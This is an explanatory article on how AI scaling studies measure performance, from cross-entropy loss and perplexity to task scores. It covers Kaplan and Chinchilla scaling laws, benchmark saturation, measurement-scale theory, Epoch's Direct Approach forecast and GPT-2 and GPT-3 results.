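# How scaling studies measure performance: from next-word loss to completed tasks

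## What a scaling study measures

A scaling study relates the performance of a series of AI systems to something that increases from one system to the next, such as the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), the amount of training data, the computation used in training, or the release date. Around 2020, performance usually meant cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. By 2026, most forecasts of AI progress relied on other measures, such as the share of programming tasks a system completes or the time those tasks take a skilled person.

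Developers still use loss to design training runs, because they can measure it on small, cheap models and extrapolate. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that loss was the most common measure and that only a minority used task scores. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still frames the problem as a mapping from compute, or from model size and data, to the loss at the end of training. But nobody can tell from a loss of 2.0 whether a model can repair a program or pass a law exam.

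Developers also began to improve their systems in ways that loss on ordinary text does not measure. They added post-training, which is any training after the next-word stage, including learning from human ratings and learning by trial and reward. They increased test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses on a task, by letting models reason longer or try more often. They also built agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser.

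### Systems, axes and a curve

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made loss the standard measure, and it also shows the parts of a scaling study most plainly. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They plotted loss on the vertical axis against model size N, dataset size D or training compute C on the horizontal axis, then fitted a curve to the points, in their case a power law. They estimated compute as C ≈ 6ND, or about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a rule that others have used ever since. By this rule, training a model of one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

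People run scaling studies mainly to get the curve, which gives a prediction for a system nobody has built yet. The evidence behind the curve is often limited. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found that only 13 trained any model larger than two billion parameters. Among the papers that reported how many data points they fitted, the number ranged from four to several hundred and was mostly below 50. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a curve stays accurate.

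Kaplan and colleagues trained all their models themselves, so they could vary one thing at a time. A study that plots performance against release date compares models from several companies, which differ in size, data, post-training and much else at once. Its curve describes how performance has changed across the field, but a developer can't use it to predict how much a tenfold larger training run would improve performance.

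### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text one token at a time. Common words are usually single tokens and rarer ones break into pieces: the main dataset of Kaplan and colleagues held 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Their models chose from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the loss depends on just one of these numbers, the probability of the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ over a text of n tokens, the loss is

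L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Researchers compute the loss on text held back from training because a model can score well on passages it was trained on by memorizing them.

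Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. In the example, the loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter on simple word-counting models, report perplexities for three models on a test set from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model that used only word frequencies had a perplexity of 962, the one that also used the previous word had 170, and the one that used the previous two had 109. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats.

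Both numbers are averages per token, so they depend on how the text is split. The three tokens in the example have a joint probability of 1/64. If another model split the same text into six tokens and gave it the same joint probability, its perplexity would be 2 rather than 4, even though it predicted the text equally well. The effect is smaller in practice. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a comparison of 19 models from five families, put the distortion at up to 21.6%. A later chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, therefore advises using perplexity mainly to compare models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. That is easy to arrange within one laboratory's series of models but usually not across companies and years, which is enough to make raw loss awkward to plot against release date.

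A lower perplexity does not guarantee a better translation or transcription, according to Jurafsky and Martin. They class perplexity as an intrinsic evaluation, which scores a model independently of any application. An extrinsic evaluation uses the model in an application and measures whether the application improves. They say people use perplexity because task performance usually improves along with it, but they recommend confirming any gain on a real task.

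### Partial credit, and pass or fail

Scoring a task means judging what the model produces, where loss judges the probability it gives to text that someone else wrote. For short answers a common score is F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Take a question whose reference answer is "Eiffel Tower", and a model that answers "Eiffel Tower in Paris". Two of the model's four words occur in the reference, so precision is 0.5. Both words of the reference occur in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

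F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

Adding something true lowers the model's score by a third. The model would get the same 0.67 for "Eiffel Tower in Rome", because F1 measures only word overlap. But F1 gives partial credit, so scores tend to rise gradually across a series of slowly improving models.

Pass-or-fail scoring gives no partial credit. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, and a program that passes nine of its ten tests has failed. Code benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. Such scores are easy to explain to an outsider and hard to dispute, but they discard information that loss retains. Suppose a model answers a four-option question by picking the option it rates most probable. Over a series of models, the probability of the right option rises from 0.05 to 0.30, while one wrong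 option stays at 0.35. The loss on the right option falls from 3.0 nats to 1.2, a large improvement, but the score stays at zero. A further small rise in probability, to 0.40, changes the score to 1.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

A task score has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score a system with no relevant ability would get. MMLU, a widely used exam of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so random guessing scores 25% on average. A score of 40% on such a test is less impressive than it looks, because a system could reach it by knowing 20% of the answers and guessing the rest. On tasks with free answers, such as writing a program, the floor is close to zero, and a whole generation of models may score so near it that the results show no differences between them.

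The ceiling is the best attainable score. It is nominally 100% but often lower in practice. If an exam's answer key is wrong for one question in twenty, a perfect test-taker would score only about 95%. Loss cannot fall to zero, because no one can fully predict what a person will write next. But the range between a useless model and the best possible one is very large, larger than on most exams. Kaplan and colleagues gave the "high ceiling and low floor" of language tasks as the reason they could follow trends over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale.

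*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Saturation is different from reaching human level, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from each other.

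The study measured the saturation of each benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

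The index's ranking of benchmarks is a better guide than the count of 29. To keep very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. For a test with 10,000 questions and scores of 95% and 93%, this gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points and an index of 0.70, just inside the "high" band. If all 10,000 questions are counted, the standard error falls to 0.34 points and the index to practically zero, which would mean the test still separates the two scores clearly. When Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice across their sample, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also doesn't account for how close scores are to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnating at a low score.

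### When "faster" means something

A benchmark score that has levelled off near its ceiling looks the same on a graph as a slowdown in AI progress. Telling them apart requires knowing what equal distances on the vertical axis represent, a problem psychologists faced long before AI researchers did. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing the information they express.

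An ordinal scale gives only order, so any relabelling that preserves the order would work as well. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, and so is the scale of mineral hardness, where a harder stone gets a higher number but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature or calendar dates, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured. The zero on an interval scale is a convention, which is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

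Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down compare the sizes of gains, which is meaningless on an ordinal scale, where only the order of scores counts. Suppose the best system on an exam scores 50% in the first year, 80% in the second and 95% in the third. The gains are 30 and 15 percentage points, so progress slowed by half. Expressed as odds (right answers per wrong answer), the same scores are 1, 4 and 19. The gains are then 3 and 15, so progress sped up fivefold. In log-odds, which many statistical models of tests use, the gains are 1.39 and 1.56, a slight acceleration. All three measures rank the systems identically, so if the exam supports only a ranking of ability, the data give no reason to prefer one of these conclusions over the others.

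Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measures into these classes. A leaderboard rank is ordinal, while training time and parameter count are ratio scales. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) both cite an objection to treating such scores as interval scales, which is that stretching or squeezing the scale in any way that preserves order gives an equally valid model. If so, the equal steps come from the statistician's choice of formula.

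Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that it ignores decades of developments in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results. The scheme works better as a warning than as a prohibition. It gives researchers a reason to check, before they announce an acceleration, whether the claim still holds under a reasonable change of scale.

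The same check applies to loss. Nats per token have a true zero, and it makes sense to say that one model's loss fell by twice as much as another's. But a fall from 3.0 to 2.9 doesn't necessarily add as much ability as a fall from 2.0 to 1.9. Likewise, the percentage of questions answered correctly is a clear measure of how many questions a model got right but an uncertain measure of its ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that size and time do have a clear scale. This is part of the appeal of the time horizon, which measures ability by the length of task a system can complete. Two hours is twice one hour, but measuring tasks in hours doesn't establish whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as hard as going from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks.

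## Loss as the measure of progress, up to 2022

In the 1990s, speech recognition researchers had a practical reason to ask whether better next-word prediction led to better transcripts. A recognizer combined an acoustic model, which scored how well each candidate word fitted the sound, with a language model, which scored how plausible the sentence was. Researchers judged the transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number of words spoken. Measuring it required a working recognizer and recorded speech. If perplexity, which can be computed from text alone, predicted word error rate, developers could skip most of that testing.

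Among similar models, lower perplexity went with fewer speech recognition errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* gives figures from an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed the language model and kept the rest of the recognizer the same. With a model that used only the previous word, perplexity was 110 and the recognizer's error rate was 7.4%. With a model that used the previous two words, perplexity fell to 58 and the error rate to 5.1%.

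Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, compared perplexity with word error rate for more than thirty models. Perplexity tracked word error rate very well among word-counting models trained on the same kind of text as the test, but less well when other types of model were included. They also devised new measures, but concluded that none predicted word error rate accurately enough to be useful. Clarkson and Rosenfeld's contemporaries Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, called the weak correlation a major problem for developers. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A new metric for stochastic language model evaluation*, proposed scoring how much less likely the model rated the actual word than its top prediction.

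Across different kinds of speech, perplexity was a poor guide. *Performance vs. Perplexity* lists conversational speech with a perplexity of 100 to 150 and an error rate of 30%, and read newspaper text with a perplexity of 200 to 250 and only 15% errors. It puts most of the difficulty down to likely words that sound alike, which perplexity ignores. The same page gives a formula that William Fisher of NIST, the US standards institute, fitted in 2000:

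word error rate (%) ≈ −12.37 + 6.48 × log₂(perplexity).

For Lee and Chen's better model, this formula gives an error rate of about 26%, five times what they measured. A formula fitted to predict task performance from perplexity could fail badly on a different recognizer and test.

### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, studied how error falls as training data grows. For each task, they chose a leading type of network and divided the training data into portions, each about twice the size of the last. They then searched for the model size that did best on each portion and scored it on a fixed validation set. The project used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

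In every field the error followed a power law, ε = a × m^b, where m is the amount of data, a is a constant and b is a negative exponent. The last column below gives the fall in error that each exponent implies for ten times the data.

| Field | Error measure | Exponent | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 26% |
| Language modelling, words | Cross-entropy per word | −0.066 | 14% |
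| Language modelling, characters | Cross-entropy per character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Image classification | Top guess wrong | −0.309 | 51% |
| Image classification | Right label not in top five guesses | −0.488 | 67% |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | −0.35 | 55% |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | −0.299 | 50% |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were smaller. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but left its slope almost unchanged, so a developer could compare designs on small datasets and expect the ranking to hold on large ones.

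The three image rows describe the same networks scored in three ways, and progress looks faster when measured by top-five error than by top-one error. The image results were flat at the start, where networks trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than guessing on any of the three measures. Hestness and colleagues expected another flat stretch at the far end, where mislabelled examples and true randomness would prevent further gains, but none of their real tasks reached it.

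### Three curves for language models

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concentrated on language and varied model size and compute as well as data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all later language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They held back 660 million tokens as a test set. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each.

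They fitted a separate power law for each resource, under conditions where the other resources did not hold the model back:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, for models trained nearly to convergence on ample data;

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, for a large model on limited data, stopped when its test loss ceased to fall;

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, for the best model size at each compute budget.

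The unit of compute in the third formula is the petaflop-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula assumes small training batches, which waste the least compute. A direct fit to runs with a fixed batch size gave an exponent of 0.057, but Kaplan and colleagues recommended 0.050 for predictions.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls steadily, but each reduction takes a large increase in scale. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95, a cut of about 5%. For the largest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats. At three billion parameters it gives 2.19, and perplexity falls from 10.0 to 8.9. Ten times the data cuts the loss by 20%. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050 ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

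Two further results suggested that loss measured something general. At a fixed parameter count, varying a network's ratio of width to depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly. And when Kaplan and colleagues tested the models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was a little higher than on the web text, but the two fell in parallel. Later in 2020, GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, roughly continued their curve beyond the range of their data.

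A pure power law eventually predicts a loss near zero, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own trends would contradict each other before that point. Their recipe for efficient training increased data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss achievable with that much data. The two curves crossed at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They conjectured that 1.7 nats might be roughly the entropy of language, the unpredictability that remains for even a perfect predictor.

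"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left open whether lower loss would bring better results on language tasks. It compared loss to economic growth, which can rise smoothly without showing which technologies are behind it, and warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". It also had no theory of why the power laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

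### A floor under the curve

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) re-examined how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, so that ten times the compute would train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion.

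They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through. Halfway through a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than that of a run planned to end there. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. Later work, summarized in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025), traced another part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of N.

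Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the loss a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss added by using a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

These constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, refitted the formula and got

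L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The original fitting program averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. Rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The uncertainty ranges were also too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying them would take about 600,000 training runs.

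The practical advice still held, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods. The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at the scale of their largest model, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the other methods. Schaeffer and colleagues found another flaw, an ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the parameter counts, and showed that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the formula, but stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use of a model may prefer a smaller one trained for longer.

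To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's division of compute to Hoffmann's had the same effect as using 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and four times the compute for the largest models of 2022.

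### Why researchers trusted loss

Loss is the quantity that next-token training minimizes, so a lower value shows directly that the training is working. It also uses test data very efficiently. All 660 million tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' test set contributed to the score, while the MMLU exam yields 15,908 right-or-wrong answers. They estimated that loss varied by about 0.02 nats between runs with different random seeds, and they expected doubling a 1.5-billion-parameter model to lower it by 0.12 nats, so even modest improvements could be distinguished from that variation.

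Loss also measures progress in small language models. Blind guessing corresponds to a particular level of loss, as the image networks showed, but even very small language models do better than that, because knowing which words are common lowers the loss a great deal. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 6.9 nats for a model with 768 parameters, far below the 10.8 nats of blind guessing, though such a model would be far too small to answer an exam question.

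Developers could use the loss from small training runs to predict the results of large ones before paying for them. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine compute budgets, the largest 3 × 10²¹ operations, and extrapolated to Gopher's budget, almost 200 times larger. Chinchilla's success is good evidence for this use of loss. But Kaplan and colleagues had also extrapolated smooth curves from small runs. Those runs shared a flaw that the close fit didn't reveal, and the resulting advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data led several laboratories to build models that were too large.

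### What a loss value leaves out

Because loss per token depends on the tokenizer, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the large constants in their formulas had no fundamental meaning. The usual remedy is to divide by something that no tokenizer changes, the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (loss in nats / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

Kaplan and colleagues' tokens averaged 4.3 characters. In plain English text a character is usually one byte, so their loss of 2.30 nats per token is 3.32 bits per token, or 0.77 bits per byte. If another tokenizer averaged three characters per token, an equally good model would have a loss of about 1.6 nats per token, but still 0.77 bits per byte.

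Which model predicts better can still depend on the test text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of writing, and reported results from 0.337 bits per byte on computer code to 1.111 on generated mathematics problems. Chinchilla beat Gopher on every part of the Pile. Jurassic-1, a 178-billion-parameter model from another company, beat Chinchilla on the mathematics problems and on a set of technical chat logs, but did much worse on books.

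Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that their loss comparison might overstate Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. Chinchilla had trained on over four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages. Although their study did the most to refine the loss curve, they therefore put more weight on exam-style tasks such as MMLU when judging Chinchilla, because they thought leakage was less of a concern there.

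The exam scores were also easier to interpret. With the corrected constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.00 nats for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a fall of a little over 1%. On MMLU, the score rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. Some of that gain may come from other changes, including a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. The fall in loss also looks larger as a share of the avoidable loss, the part above the floor of 1.82, which shrank by about a seventh. Still, nobody could have worked out from the 0.03-nat fall how many more exam questions Chinchilla would answer correctly.

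Small gains in prediction can make a large difference on long tasks. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of a task that needs 1,000 correct steps in a row. At 99.9% reliability per step, the model finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors occur at random. If a model always fails at one kind of step, higher average reliability won't help until that step improves.

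Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, doubt that loss is the right quantity to extrapolate. Like Ito and colleagues in 1999, they looked at how the correct token compares with the alternatives. They split the loss into one part that depends only on the correct token's rank among the model's guesses and two parts that depend on the probabilities. Across 32 models, only the rank part followed a power law. They argue that this part makes up a shrinking share of the loss as models grow, which explains why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a power law predicts. Their evidence is suggestive at best. With all the models pooled, the rank part fits a power law only slightly better than the whole loss (R² of 0.86 against 0.84 on Wikipedia text). An irreducible floor like Hoffmann and colleagues' would also produce the same slowdown.

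### From loss to a forecast

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made the most direct attempt to forecast AI capabilities from loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) tried to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A well-known earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution, and its estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu's method, the Direct Approach, started from the loss curve instead.

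They assumed that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the program must play at about grandmaster level. The equivalent for text is k, the number of tokens a judge must read to tell whether a human or the model wrote them. A model that can pass as human for longer could presumably take over longer tasks.

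Information theory connects k to loss. The cross-entropy of a model q on human text p splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the text. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge against the hypothesis that the model wrote it. If Hoffmann and colleagues' E equals the entropy of text, the divergence is simply L − E. An ideal judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 nats of net evidence on average. Real judges miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu added a slowdown factor s:

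k ≈ s × 1.76 / (L − E).

Using the published constants, Chinchilla's loss L is about 0.25 nats per token above the irreducible loss E. An ideal judge would need about 7 tokens to tell the model's text from human text, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 360, which is less than a page.

The other two inputs were guesses. Members of Epoch's staff gave a slowdown factor of roughly 10 to 289 and a required k of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens, which is the range from a short paper to a book in length. With a slowdown of 50 and a k of 20,000 tokens, both near the middle of their ranges on a log scale, L − E must fall to 0.0044 nats. Under the published constants, this takes about 10³⁵ operations, while the largest training runs at the time had used about 10²⁵. To convert the compute requirement into a date, Barnett and Besiroglu added assumptions about better algorithms, cheaper hardware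 and higher spending.

They described the result as a soft upper bound on the compute required, because a system can be competent without passing as human. For example, a Go program may play superbly in a style no one would mistake for a human's. A judge might also identify a model by a harmless punctuation habit, and the method would include the extra compute needed to remove that habit.

An extrapolation over ten orders of magnitude is very sensitive to the fitted constants. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected values, the same slowdown and the same k require about 3 × 10³² operations, roughly 400 times fewer than with the original values, even though the correction barely changed the advice on how to train Chinchilla.

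A commenter on the forum post *A proposed method for forecasting AI* objected to treating E as the entropy of text, arguing that E is only the loss that one architecture and training method would approach on one dataset, and has no necessary connection to human ability. The objection is serious because the method requires an extremely accurate E. The standard error on the corrected E is 0.03 nats, about seven times the gap of 0.0044 that the model must reach. If the true entropy of text were 0.03 nats below E, a judge with a slowdown of 50 would always identify the model within about 3,000 tokens, however much compute went into training it. A different architecture might do better, but Hoffmann and colleagues' curve would not describe it.

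In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, the post that introduced the idea, Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting, but that existing models were probably even worse. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later version that readers could adjust, suggested that AI would have dramatic effects on science and the economy within several decades, though Epoch cautioned that this was not its authors' overall view. Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed measuring the slowdown factor by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until they could say whether a person or a model had written it. They also called for research on how loss relates to benchmark scores.

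## Question-answering scores beside the loss curve, 2019 to 2021

OpenAI reported task scores alongside perplexity the year before Kaplan and colleagues published their loss curves. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained four models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the largest of which is GPT-2. They tested the models "zero-shot", meaning without training them on the tasks or giving them examples.

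One task was CoQA, a reading test in which the questions about a passage form a conversation. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and the prompt "A:", then scored the text it produced next. GPT-2 got an F1 of 55 (these tests multiply F1 by 100), against 89 for humans. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had been trained on CoQA's 127,000 question-answer pairs. But GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. An average F1 doesn't show this, and a score of 50 could mean either that half the answers are perfect and half worthless or that every answer partly overlaps with the reference answer.

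Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Radford and colleagues showed the CoQA scores only in a plot, but they printed the numbers for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The table also gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
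| 117 million | 46.0% | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 10.9 | 40.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% | 8.6 | 35.8 |

Each doubling in model size added fewer points of LAMBADA accuracy than the last, about six at first and three at the end. The gains were much steadier relative to loss. Accuracy rose at a rate of 26 to 29 points per nat of reduction in loss on the newspaper text, even though the two tests have little in common. Four models are not much evidence, but the pattern is consistent with loss measuring something general.

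### Eight models and two curves

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran the first large test of whether lower loss leads to better task scores. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 300 billion tokens each. The loss followed Kaplan and colleagues' power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight deviation. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the loss might be falling only because the models were learning quirks of the training text, and offered the task results as evidence against this.

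"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested each model in three settings. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one worked example, and few-shot prompts added as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so any benefit from the examples came from having them in the prompt.

For multiple-choice questions, the model didn't have to write anything. Brown and colleagues computed the probability it gave to each option and took the most probable one as its answer. Longer options have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so they usually compared the probability per token. On three tests they instead divided by how probable the option was without the question:

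score = P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:").

A multiple-choice score depends partly on the formula that turns a model's probabilities into a choice. Suppose the question is what melts ice fastest, and the model gives "the sun" a probability of 0.02 and "a hot pan" 0.01. "The sun" scores higher partly because it is a common phrase. To correct for this, one rule divides each probability by the answer's probability after a bare "Answer:" without the question. Those probabilities are 0.004 and 0.0005, so the ratios are 5 and 20, and "a hot pan" is chosen. Brown and colleagues used this rule where it raised scores on a separate development set.

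For free-text answers the model did have to write, and the score was F1, exact match with a reference answer, or BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, depending on the custom for each test. These are GPT-3's results on six tests:

| Test | Measure | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
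| SQuAD 2.0 (passage questions, some unanswerable) | F1 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| QuAC (student questioning a teacher) | F1 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Accuracy | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | Accuracy | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 68.0% |

The best earlier systems on the four reading tests had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. GPT-3 came close to them on CoQA but was far behind on the other three. On TriviaQA, it beat a fine-tuned system that could look up documents.

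The tasks also scaled differently. TriviaQA scores rose smoothly with model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models store more facts. Size helped only a little on PIQA, a test of everyday physics. On ANLI, where people had written questions to fool language models, every model below 175 billion parameters scored about 33%, which is what guessing among three options would give. Arithmetic scores jumped between the two largest models. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

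Lower loss brought better scores on most tasks, as Brown and colleagues said. But the same fall in loss brought a large gain on one test and none on another, and no one could predict from the loss curve which tests would improve. Brown and colleagues suggested that this was partly because next-token training counts every token equally, whether or not it matters for any task.

### How the prompt moves a score

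The word to be predicted in a LAMBADA passage is always the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the text given to the model indicates this. Most of GPT-2's errors were sensible continuations that could not end the sentence. Radford and colleagues therefore excluded common function words from the model's answers, which raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%. Enlarging the model from 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters produced a smaller gain.

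Brown and colleagues instead rewrote each passage with a blank at the end and put completed examples in the prompt, from which the model could infer that the answer was a single word. GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4% with many examples but fell to 72.5% with only one, perhaps because a single example did not establish the pattern.

The new format also made accuracy rise more steeply with size. It lowered the smallest model's score by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, widening the gap between them by about 30 points. The scaling curve for the same eight models can therefore be quite different depending on the format.

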